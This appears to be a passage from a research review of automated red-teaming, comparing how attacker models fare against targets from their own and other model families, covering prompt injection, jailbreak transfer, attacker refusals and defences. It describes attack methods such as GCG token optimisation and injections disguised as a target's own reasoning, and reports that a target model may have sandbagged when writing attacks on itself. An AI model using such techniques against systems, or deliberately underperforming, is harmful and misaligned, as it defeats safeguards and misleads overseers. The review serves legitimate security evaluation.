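Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method. They add that attackers trained against a particular target often do poorly against newer ones. An attacker trained mainly against GPT models could therefore be unusually effective against them, whichever family the attacker itself came from. Anyone testing for a family effect needs to know which targets the attacker was trained against. OpenAI's GPT-Red, for example, was trained against a varied collection of defending models, according to Wallace and colleagues.

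### A newer grid

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) tested prompt injection on a grid of current models in 100 simulated tasks. The attacker had to make the target call a harmless but unrelated software tool with exactly the right details, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the task was to book a tutoring session. A fixed rule, rather than a judge model, checked whether the target had made the call.

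Sixteen copies of the attacker model worked on each task, sharing notes and building on one another's best attempts. The paper reports how often the targets resisted. Subtracting those figures from 100 gives the attackers' success rates within 150 queries:

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
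| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

None of the three Flash attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon. A developer that had used only those attackers, whether one or all three, would have reported a perfect result. Argon itself, used as the attacker, succeeded in 13 of the 100 tasks, and in 34 when it could use the full allowance of 320 queries. For an attacker with no successes in 100 tasks, the usual 95% upper limit on its true success rate is about 3%, but that limit does not apply to stronger attackers.

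Most of Argon's advantage as an attacker looks like general strength. When Argon replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, the success rate rose by 39 percentage points against Gemini 3.7 Flash but by only 8 against Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was already failing most of the time. The odds of success rose by similar factors, 5.2 and 4.0. Kurakin and colleagues read the attack records and found that the Argon agents checked one another's results more often, moved to promising approaches sooner and worded their injections less suspiciously.

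When weak attackers never succeed, researchers can't tell whether a strong attacker has a special advantage against that target. The zeros in the table are compatible with a true success rate as high as 3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash against Argon, but also with a rate of only 0.1%. If the rate is 3% and Argon's general strength multiplies the odds of success by five, Argon would be expected to succeed against itself about 13% of the time, which is what the test found. If the rate is 0.1%, the same calculation gives only about 0.5%, and Argon would be far more effective against itself than its general strength predicts.

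#### The missing quarter of the grid

The Gemini attackers succeeded far more often against the three open models from other developers than against recent Gemini models. This may be because recent Gemini models have better defences, or because Gemini attackers are less effective against other Gemini models. The table can't distinguish between these explanations because all four attackers are Gemini models.

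Kurakin and colleagues also ran attackers from other developers, but only against two Gemini targets:

| Attacker | Success against Gemini 3.6 Flash | Success against Gemini 4 Argon | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 85% | 0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 3.3% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 3.1% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83% | 0.9% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97% | 13% | 87.4% |

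ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Models that scored higher on it were mostly better attackers, but GLM-5.3 attacked no better than Kimi K3 despite its much higher score. The paper gives two figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash, 89% in the main grid and 83% in this comparison, so differences of a few points between attackers mean little.

Together, the two sets of results still can't show whether there is an own-family effect, because no attacker from outside Google was run against a target from outside Google. If Gemini attackers did worse against Gemini targets because of shared family, a formula without a family term could produce the same figures with lower vulnerability values for the Gemini targets and higher strength values for the other developers' attackers. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to run attackers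 such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 against the open models.

#### Information can make up for weakness

The success of a weaker attacker also depends on what it can see. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could read Argon's private reasoning during the attack, its success rate rose from 0% to 8%. Kurakin and colleagues also gave most attackers a prepared list of strategies that had worked before. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, the list had very different effects on the two attackers they compared:

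| Strategies available | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 65% |
| Prepared list | 27% | 66% |
| No list at first, but successful strategies saved for later tasks | 39% | 95% |

The prepared list tripled the weaker attacker's success but made almost no difference to the stronger one. The gap between two attackers can therefore depend on the help they receive. The researchers compiled the list by attacking an older Gemini model, so it might help more against Gemini targets than against others. An evaluator comparing model families could avoid this problem by starting every attacker with an empty list.

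### When the attacker refuses

Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write an attack can look like one. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) found in preliminary tests that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to generate attacks. A refusal differs from a weak attack because the target receives nothing to respond to.

Refusal rates in the attacker's role vary widely between model families. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained single models to play both attacker and target, so that each role would improve against the other. They then checked several thousand attacks from each model for refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused 25.3% of the time, while three sizes of Qwen2.5 refused between 0.04% and 0.11% of the time.

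Liu and colleagues also started from a version of Llama already modified to remove its refusals, and it still refused 7.2% of the time. The training had taught this model to refuse harmful requests when it was the target, and that behavior probably carried over when it was the attacker. Refusals could also vary between saved versions of the same model. One version of Llama refused to rewrite a harmless question about Cambodian history, while another completed every request in the same comparison.

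#### How refusals make a target look safe

Suppose an attacker refuses in a share *r* of cases, and the target fails in a share *s* of the attacks it receives. If the evaluator counts refusals as unsuccessful attacks, the measured success rate is (1 − *r*)*s*. For example, if the attacker refuses 85% of the time and the target fails in 40% of the attacks it receives, the measured success rate is only 6%.

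Allowing more attempts can compensate for refusals that occur at random, but not for an attacker that always refuses the same requests. An attacker whose attacks each have a 10% chance of success would succeed in 93% of cases over 25 attempts if it never refused. If it refused a random quarter of its attempts, it would succeed in 86%. If it refused every attempt in a quarter of the cases, it would succeed in only 70%, and no number of attempts could raise the figure above 75%.

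Refusals can also make an attacker look unusually well or poorly suited to a particular target. Suppose a willing attacker succeeds 80% of the time against target X and 10% against target Y. A second attacker writes equally good attacks but refuses a quarter of the time whichever target it faces, so it succeeds 60% and 7.5% of the time. The odds of success are 36 times higher against X than against Y for the first attacker, but only 18.5 times higher for the second. In a logit analysis, the second attacker would therefore appear unusually weak against X, even though it refuses equally often against both targets.

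An attacker's refusals may also depend on the target. Owiredu-Ashley trained Llama 3.1 70B to write attacks without refusing, then ran it for up to ten rounds against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each target had one conversation for each of five goals. The attacker succeeded in two of the five conversations with Claude and in one of five with each of the others. It refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that Gemini's own refusals may have contained wording that triggered the attacker's remaining safety training.

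Those refusals reduced the number of attacks Gemini faced, but they probably had little effect on its overall result. The paper describes them as three of ten possible turns, but its average of 8.2 rounds over five conversations implies about 41 rounds in total. Three of the four successful attacks also came in the first round, so losing a few later turns may not have mattered much. With only one conversation per goal, the difference between two successes and one is too small to rank the targets. The study is more useful as a warning that an attacker's refusal rate may change with the target, which evaluators can't correct for by applying the same adjustment to every target.

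#### Leaving refusals out of the calculation

An evaluator can instead exclude refusals and calculate the success rate from the remaining attacks. This works if the attacker refuses at random. But attackers may refuse some subjects more than others, and then the remaining attacks are not a fair sample. For instance, an attacker that refused to write cybersecurity attacks would have missed the subject on which Opus 4.8 did worst in the red-team study described earlier, and excluding the refusals would not have revealed those failures.

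Comparing two attackers only on cases that both attempted is fairer, but it narrows the test further. If one attacker refuses 30% of the cases and the other refuses a different 30%, only 40% remain. The cases that look most dangerous are the most likely to be lost. Refusals can also remove whole pairings from a grid, as GPT-5.6's did in the Petri study by Slater and colleagues.

#### Failures that don't look like refusals

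Some attackers stop attacking without refusing. In early tests with conversations of up to 30 turns, Owiredu-Ashley's attacker began to drift from its goal after about 15 turns and copied the target's friendly tone. By the end, it was thanking the target for its insights. An evaluator who logged only the attacker's refusals would have counted these conversations as attacks that the target had resisted. Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations to ten rounds and told the attacker to keep to its goal.

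Attackers can also withdraw after they succeed. Hagendorff and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had obtained harmful material, objected on ethical grounds and ended its attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and asked nothing more, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for details. As a result, Grok 3 Mini had the highest average harm score over the whole conversation (2.19 out of 5, compared with 1.85 for DeepSeek-R1), even though DeepSeek-R1 had the highest share of maximally harmful results. The attacker that looks stronger therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts the worst response or averages them all.

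Technical faults can look like refusals too. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tested language models as attackers on a deliberately vulnerable computer system in 400 runs. In the first draft, the researchers confused refusals with failures at the companies hosting the models, and they had to reclassify the runs. Their software had not retried requests when the service hosting Claude was overloaded, which made Claude look less reliable than it was. They recommend recording refusals and hosting failures separately and running each combination at least 30 times.

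### How refusals limit the choice of attackers

Researchers often avoid refusals by choosing attackers that rarely refuse. Panfilov and colleagues note that earlier studies usually used models with little safety training, such as Vicuna-13B and Mixtral-8x7B. Slater and colleagues chose Grok 4.5 as an auditor partly because it has fewer guardrails. These choices save time, but if many studies use the same few permissive model families, their results may agree because the attackers behave similarly. Such studies also provide little evidence about how models from stricter families behave as attackers.

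Training models to stop refusing widens the choice of attackers, but it can change them in other ways. In the grid of 600 pairs, this training changed exam scores by no more than four percentage points. But on an instruction-following test, Qwen2.5 models with at least 7 billion parameters lost 14 to 18 points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost almost nothing. An attacker has to follow detailed instructions over many attempts, so the training may have weakened some families more than others. This loss would appear as lower attacker strength in a crossed design, but it would not show up in a comparison based only on exam scores.

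This kind of training also requires access to a model's parameters, which outsiders do not have for most GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Panfilov and colleagues therefore used those families only as targets. Their grid includes many same-family pairs among open models, but it can't show whether GPT, Claude or Gemini attackers find more or fewer failures in targets from their own family. Kurakin and colleagues work for Gemini's developer, so they could run Gemini attackers with the safety classifiers switched off.

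Researchers could also include stricter models by giving attackers harmless goals. An attacker asked to trigger an unrelated blood-pressure entry has less reason to refuse than one asked to obtain instructions for a crime. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to separate a target's resistance to injected instructions from its reluctance to do harm, but the same design could let researchers compare attackers from more families without first changing the models. The results would apply to prompt injection and might not carry over to attacks that seek harmful content.

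## Do attackers do better or worse against their own family?

Attackers could plausibly do better or worse against their own family. Models in a family share much of their training, so they probably share some weaknesses, and an attacker may try the kinds of pressure that would work on itself. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found evidence of shared weaknesses. Jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safety training) that worked reliably on one model worked more often on models built from the same base than on models with a different base. But a shared weakness helps only if something leads the attacker towards inputs that exploit it.

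Shared training could also make an attacker less effective against its own family. For example, a developer might train all its models to resist pressure from users but give little thought to instructions hidden in calendar entries. An attacker from that family might then try only user pressure, which the target resists best. The Grok auditor that drew less sycophancy from a Grok target than expected would fit this pattern.

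An attacker could do both better and worse against its own family. It might do unusually well on the shared weaknesses it tests for and miss the rest. Its success rate could then be the same against models inside and outside its family, even though it finds a narrower range of failures within the family.

### Four older models in every combination

In *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming*, Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is a better attacker against its own type. They ran two sizes of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B as attackers, each against all four models, including itself. These models are several generations old, but such a complete set of pairings is rare.

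The attacker received one of 100 harmful questions as its goal and could open the conversation however it liked, without revealing what it wanted. After five turns, the researchers took the most harmful response in the conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The averages were:

| Attacker | Llama 2 13B as target | Llama 2 70B as target | GPT-3.5 as target | Mixtral as target |
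|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.92 |
| Mixtral | 1.35 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 2.64 |

Kour and colleagues ranked the attackers for each target, and Mixtral came first every time. The target's own model came second against Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5, and the larger Llama came second against Llama 2 13B. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that models attack their own type more effectively.

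Ranking attackers within each column leaves their general strength in the comparison, so Mixtral's overall advantage could hide an own-model effect in the other three. The crossed-design formula removes it. Applied to the published averages, the formula gives these predictions for the four cases in which a model attacked itself:

| Model attacking itself | Predicted score | Actual score | Difference |
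|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.10 | 1.26 | +0.16 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.35 | 1.46 | +0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.47 | 1.59 | +0.12 |
| Mixtral | 2.30 | 2.64 | +0.34 |

All four models did better against themselves than their general strength as attackers and weakness as targets predict. The differences remain on a logit scale, where they range from +0.22 to +0.36. This check matters because the original scoring scale could have produced the pattern even with no own-model effect. In this grid, the stronger attackers also tended to be the weaker targets, so self-attacks pair a strong attacker with a weak target (Mixtral) or a weak attacker with a strong target (Llama 2 13B). If strength and weakness multiply instead of adding, both kinds of pair will score above an additive prediction.

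Chance is harder to rule out. There are 24 ways to match the four attackers one-to-one with the four targets, and matching each model with itself gives the highest total on both scales. If it made no difference whether a model faced itself, this matching would still come out highest about one time in 24. The published averages have no error bars, so readers can't check how stable each one is.

The grid therefore offers modest evidence that a model attacks itself better than expected. The evidence about families is weaker, since Llama is the only family with two members. The two pairings of different-sized Llamas also scored above their predictions, but by less than 0.1 points. GPT-3.5 was both a judge and a participant, but this probably matters little here. If it was lenient towards its own responses, every score in the GPT-3.5 column would be lower, and the formula would count this as lower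 target weakness.

#### Newer grids without a family test

Other studies include own-family pairs but analyse something else. Hagendorff and colleagues ran attackers from the DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families against nine targets, including a member of each family. Their main rankings score each attacker by the share of requests on which it got a maximally harmful response from at least one target, and each target by the share on which it gave such a response to at least one attacker. DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest attacker and DeepSeek-V3 the weakest target, both at 90%. A study that used only those two models would probably have found a very high success rate, but R1's general strength as an attacker and V3's general weakness as a target could explain all of it.

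*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* has the largest grid, which also includes many pairs of open models where the attacker and target come from the same family. The paper reports the success rate for each pair, but its statistical model has no term for shared family. Somebody could add that term and refit the model to the published results without running new attacks.

### Qwen and Gemma against the same target

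A more recent comparison suggests the opposite. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, tested prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel booking, Slack messaging and general office work. The target carries out an ordinary request, such as paying a bill, and reads one piece of material that the attacker has altered. The attacker can insert its text only once and can't intervene afterwards.

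Zhu and Yang trained their attackers on partial as well as complete success. For each malicious goal, they had a reference list of the software actions needed to achieve it. If the target carried out the first three of four actions in order, the attack scored 0.75. The attacker wrote several versions of each attack, and training on pairs of these versions made it more likely to write the kind that got the target further through the list. Pairs with a larger difference in score had more weight in training.

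In the main experiment, both models were from the Qwen family. Zhu and Yang considered this realistic because an organisation testing its own system usually knows which model it uses and can choose a related attacker. They then switched to Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as the target and compared two attackers:

| Attacker | Target | Attack success rate | Average progress towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
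| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-4B | 41.8% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B | 29.3% | 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-4B | not tested | not tested |

On both measures, the Qwen attacker did better against Gemma than Gemma did against itself. Zhu and Yang conclude that an attack's success depends more on the attacker's ability to find weaknesses than on whether the attacker and target belong to the same family.

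That conclusion is reasonable for someone choosing between these two attackers, but it doesn't show whether there is an own-family effect. Qwen3.5-9B may be the stronger attacker overall. Gemma could then have an advantage against itself that is too small to make up for the difference in strength, or a disadvantage that makes the difference look larger.

The missing fourth result, the Gemma attacker's success rate against Qwen3-4B, would distinguish between these possibilities. If sharing a family made no difference, the gap between the two attackers should be the same on the logit scale against both targets, so the missing rate should be about 35%. A lower rate would mean that attackers do relatively well against their own families, and a higher rate would mean that they do relatively badly. But with only two families, the comparison couldn't show whether shared family was the cause.

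The difference between the attackers is also uncertain. Each success rate is an average that weights the four settings equally, although the office-work setting has 82 test cases and the travel and Slack settings have only 14 and 16. One travel case can therefore move the average by up to 1.8 percentage points, and a few could account for the whole 5.5-point gap. Zhu and Yang tested their main results for statistical significance but reported no such test for this comparison.

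### When a model helps to attack itself

If attackers do better against models from their own family, the reason might be something like self-knowledge. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, tested what a model can contribute to an attack on itself. They split the attacker's work between a critic, which diagnoses why an attack failed, and a proposer, which writes the next attempt.

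The target can do either job itself, in the same session in which it has just resisted the attack, or the job can go to a separate session of the same model, which has only the information the researchers give it. Kang and colleagues compared three arrangements on simulated tasks in telecoms, customer management, office workflows and coding. Some attacks were harmful requests from the user, and others were instructions hidden in outside material. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated system ended up in the state the attack was meant to produce.

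| Who diagnoses the failure | Who writes the next attack | Harmful requests | Hidden instructions | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

Having the target diagnose its own resistance raised the success rate by 5.9 percentage points. Having it also write the next attack lowered the rate by 17 points, to below the rate without the target's help. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%.

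#### Session and context, not family

Kang and colleagues used the same model as target, critic and proposer within each comparison. Every attack in the study is therefore a model attacking itself, with no attacker from another family as a baseline. The differences in results come from where the work took place and what information was available there, so they can't show whether GPT-5.1 attacks itself better or worse than Gemini would attack it.

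A fresh session of the target model diagnosed failed attacks worse than the target itself did. The target still had its instructions, the results of its actions and, in some systems, its own reasoning from the failed attack. This is evidence that a model's useful knowledge of why it resists attacks doesn't come from training alone.

When Kang and colleagues removed the reasoning from that record, attacks became less successful in all four settings they tested. With Claude Opus 4.7, success fell from 42% to 25% for harmful requests and from 31% to 17% for hidden instructions. With GPT-5.1, it fell from 71% to 65% for harmful requests and from 82% to 67% for hidden instructions. A written diagnosis can be passed to any attacker, so an evaluator could give an outside model much of this advantage, though Kang and colleagues didn't test this.

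#### Why the target wrote worse attacks

Refusals explain only part of the drop. Kang and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 in two agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. In OpenClaw, the refusal rate rose from almost zero to 84% when the target had to write the attacks. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, it reached only 3.6%, yet success on harmful requests fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused in 71% to 80% of tasks under all three arrangements, so its refusals depended little on the source of the attack.

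Kang and colleagues suggest that when GPT-5.1 did not refuse, it may have written weaker attacks than it could have, a behaviour known as sandbagging. They say the results are consistent with sandbagging but don't establish a motive. A simpler possible explanation is that the separate attacker works in a session designed for finding attacks, with a record of earlier attempts, while the target has to switch to attacking in the middle of another task.

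The penalty was smaller in a follow-up with GPT-5.5 on a selected set of tasks. Having the target diagnose and a separate session write again worked best, but letting the target do both was only 2.4 to 10.6 percentage points worse. In three of the four comparisons, letting the target do both worked slightly better than using separate sessions for both jobs. How well a model attacks itself from inside its own session therefore depends on the model and the software around it.

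In own-family tests, an attacker's refusal to continue an attack in the same session could look like a family blind spot. An evaluator comparing a GPT attacker with a Gemini attacker on a GPT target should therefore run both in fresh sessions and give them the same information about earlier failures. A single attacker can also combine several models. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) found that dividing the writing of an attack between different models often worked better than using one model, but the best combination depended on the method.

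### GPT-Red and its relatives

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the most intensively trained example of a model that attacks its own family. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained it further, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. They rewarded GPT-Red when it made a defending model fail in a valid way, and the defenders when they resisted and still completed their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

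The choice of defenders affected what the attacker learned. In early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow range of strategies. When only the attacker was training, it got good at beating that defender but did worse against others. With several defenders, it learned to probe each one for its own weaknesses. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often failed against the rest.

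#### Results on successive GPT models

Wallace and colleagues first compared attackers on scenarios from a 2025 public prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it had to write one attack without testing it. It did better when it could test its attacks on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red had not been trained on any of these scenarios.

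GPT-Red also tried to extract private data from a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten unfamiliar scenarios. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept succeeding on harder ones.

GPT-Red's success rate in the competition scenarios fell with each model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and models since GPT-5.2 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. The figures therefore show that OpenAI's models became much better at resisting this line of attackers, but not how much of that improvement would apply to an attacker that uses different methods.

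Wallace and colleagues checked for narrow learning by keeping some material out of GPT-5.6's training. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from every domain and the whole domain of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. It also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error. Its resistance to the human attacks is the best sign that the improvement extends beyond GPT-Red, although the competitors wrote them for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

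#### No model from a rival laboratory

All the target models named in the study are from OpenAI. The only target that might use another company's model is an AI agent, built by the company Andon Labs, that runs a vending-machine business in OpenAI's office. The paper doesn't identify the agent's underlying model. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against this agent, including changing the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

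GPT-Red's high success against earlier GPT models and low success against GPT-5.6 therefore don't show whether attackers do better or worse against their own family. The humans in the competition are the only attackers from outside the family, and the study compares them with GPT attackers on a single target. To test this, OpenAI would need to run GPT-Red and an outside attacker against both a GPT model and a model from another family, such as Claude or Gemini.

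Even if GPT-Red had a clear advantage against GPT models, this might be because it trained against GPT defenders, not because it was derived from GPT-5.5. Training an attacker from another family against the same defenders would help separate these explanations.

GPT-Red learned to disguise malicious text as the target's own private reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted a chat-based version of this attack 5.2% of the time, compared with 95.9% for GPT-5.6. A GPT attacker may be better than an attacker from another family at imitating how a GPT model reasons. But other researchers discovered the same kind of attack independently, so finding it doesn't require GPT-Red's training.

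### How many failures, and which ones

The direct tests differ on whether attackers do better or worse against their own family, and they measure different things. In the grid by Kour and colleagues, models did somewhat better against themselves than the formula predicts. In the study by Slater and colleagues, Grok did worse than predicted at eliciting sycophancy from itself, with no clear effect for reward hacking. Zhu and Yang found that an outside attacker beat a related one, but they can't separate the effect of family from that of strength. Neither Kang and colleagues nor the GPT-Red study compared attackers and targets across families. These results are consistent with an own-family effect that is small, or one that varies by model, method and type of failure.

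None of the studies compares which failures related and unrelated attackers found in the same target. Suppose a related and an unrelated attacker each succeed in 30 of 100 cases. The own-family effect, measured as a difference in success rates, could be zero whether or not those cases overlap. But if none overlap, an evaluator who used only the related attacker would miss half of the 60 known failures.

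In Hagendorff and colleagues' tests, weaker attackers found failures that the strongest one, DeepSeek-R1, missed. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 63 of the 70 requests (90%), and the three weaker attackers added another five, for a total of 68. These totals combine nine targets, so they don't show whether attackers do better or worse against their own family.

Kang and colleagues come closest to describing which failures each arrangement found, because they divide their results by type of harm. Having the target diagnose failed attacks raised the overall success rate. But in one set of attacks, which used hidden instructions to obtain improper refunds, success fell for all three combinations of model and software, with the largest drop from 61.9% to 28.6%. In another set, which aimed to reveal phone numbers, success rose from 50% to 100% for one combination and from 20% to 60% for another. The categories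 are small, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Both arrangements used the same model, so even a fixed pairing of attacker and target can find different kinds of failure when the attacker receives different information.

An evaluator could test for the same thing across families by recording each attacker's result on every case, not just the total. They could then compare the number of failures that only the outside attacker found with the number that a second run of the related attacker would add. Without that second run, ordinary variation between attempts would look like a difference in what the two attackers can find.

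## Why attacks built on one model often work on its relatives

Two models, which may come from different families, can shape an attack. One writes it, and early versions are tested on the other to find out what works. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used GPT-5 to write injections and refine them against Qwen3-4B, a small open model from a different family. They also tested GCG, which doesn't use a model to write the attack. A program swaps tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and keeps the swaps that make the target model more likely to comply.

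The own-family effect concerns the model that writes an attack, while transfer studies measure the influence of the source, the model on which the attack is refined. Researchers then try the attack, unchanged, on models that weren't used to develop it. If attacks refined on one Qwen model work well on other Qwen models, the reason may be that Qwen models share weaknesses. That result wouldn't show whether a Qwen model is good at writing attacks against its relatives.

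### Similar activations

When a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations or a representation. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) proposed in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that attacks transfer because models represent prompts in similar ways. For example, an attack might work by making a model represent a harmful request as if it were harmless. If another model represents prompts in the same way, the attack should have the same effect on it.

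Researchers can't compare two models' activations number by number, because the lists differ in length and the positions in them don't correspond. Angell and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the end of each one, four-fifths of the way through the model's layers. For each instruction, they then found the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is:

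similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in at least one

If two models agree on 50 of every 100 neighbours, they share 50 of 150 distinct links, so their similarity is 0.33. Few pairs scored above 0.5, which requires agreement on about 67 of every 100. Using harmless instructions to measure similarity kept the models' refusal training from influencing the scores.

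The researchers applied 33 known attack strategies to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each pair of models, they checked how well an attack's average harm score on one predicted whether it would succeed on the other at least once in ten responses. Predictions were good for every highly similar pair. They were also good for some dissimilar pairs, perhaps because some strategies are stronger than others against almost any model. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

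This test measures whether the attacks that succeed on the second model are the ones that scored highest on the first. Unlike a simple success rate, it doesn't depend on how many attacks succeed, so a well-defended target doesn't automatically look like a poor match for the first model.

#### Making two models more alike

To find out whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours per 100. Attacks that worked on the imitator, both standard ones and new ones built on it, then transferred better to the model it had imitated.

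The same training hardly changed the similarity of models within a family. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because smaller models in a family often learn from a larger one or from the same data. If so, a shared developer matters only because its models usually share training. Attacks could therefore transfer more readily than the models' names suggest when one company's model was trained on the outputs of another's.

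The improvement may have another explanation. The imitators also trained on 5,120 of their own refusals, to preserve their safety training. If this made them harder to attack, only stronger attacks would have worked on them, and these would transfer better to any target. Testing attacks built on a copy trained the same way on a third model's answers would show how much of the improvement came from imitating the particular target.

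### Similarity within and across families

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, studied transfer with GCG attacks and a different measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA starts with a table of how alike the activations are for every pair of prompts. It then compares the two models' tables:

CKA = ⟨*K*₁, *K*₂⟩ / (‖*K*₁‖ ‖*K*₂‖)

*K*₁ and *K*₂ are the centred tables, with their average levels removed. The numerator multiplies matching entries and sums the results, and the denominator adjusts for each table's overall size. A value near 1 means the models represent the same prompts as similar, and a value near 0 means their patterns of similarity are unrelated.

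The researchers grouped 13 models into three families and compared the ranking of pairs by similarity with their ranking by transfer success:

| Measure of similarity | Correlation within families | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | +0.91 | −0.34 |
| Variance explained | +0.72 | −0.51 |
| Representational similarity analysis | +0.74 | −0.69 |
| Distance ratio | +0.57 | −0.30 |

Attacks transferred much more between models with more similar activations when the models came from the same family, but somewhat less when they came from different families, so similar activations can't fully explain transfer. One possible explanation is that models in the same family usually have comparable safety training, while differences in safety training across families hide the effect of similarity. For example, a well-defended model may resist attacks built on a poorly defended one even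 if their activations are quite similar.

The correlation of 0.91 also calls for some caution. It combines pairs from three families, so a family whose members were both very alike and poorly defended could produce much of it. If the 13 models were divided about evenly, there would be only 22 pairs within families, and each model would appear in several of them. Wertheizer and colleagues also left out models they considered outliers, and they measured CKA on harmful prompts, where two models may look alike partly because they refuse the same things.

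#### Pushing two models apart

Wertheizer and colleagues used their findings to build a defence. They trained a small add-on that moves a model's activations for harmful prompts away from those of a second model. Other parts of the training encourage refusals and preserve normal behaviour. On five defended models, at most 1.1% of transferred attacks succeeded. For Mistral 7B, the rate had been 36% without the defence.

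This is weaker evidence about the cause than the imitation experiment, although it looks like the reverse of it. No transferred attacks on Mistral succeeded even without the part of the training that pushes the models apart. The remaining training had made the model refuse far more often, and its refusals of harmless requests rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 under the full method. Pushing the models apart therefore made the defence usable, but it was not needed to block transfer.

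Pushing alone also stopped nearly all attacks, but at the strength needed for full protection it damaged ordinary answers. Trouble producing coherent text will itself cause a model to fail to comply with attacks. The best anchors came from other model families, which is surprising if related models share the most dangerous similarities.

### Optimised text in agents

Hofer and colleagues tested transfer on AgentDojo, a benchmark Zhu and Yang also used. Hofer's team used GCG to add 15 tokens before the malicious instruction and 15 after it, refining these tokens on Qwen3-4B. They kept 20 tasks on which the attacks had worked and ran the same text on seven other models. Some attacks targeted a single task, while "universal" ones had to work on many.

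| Target | Single-task attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

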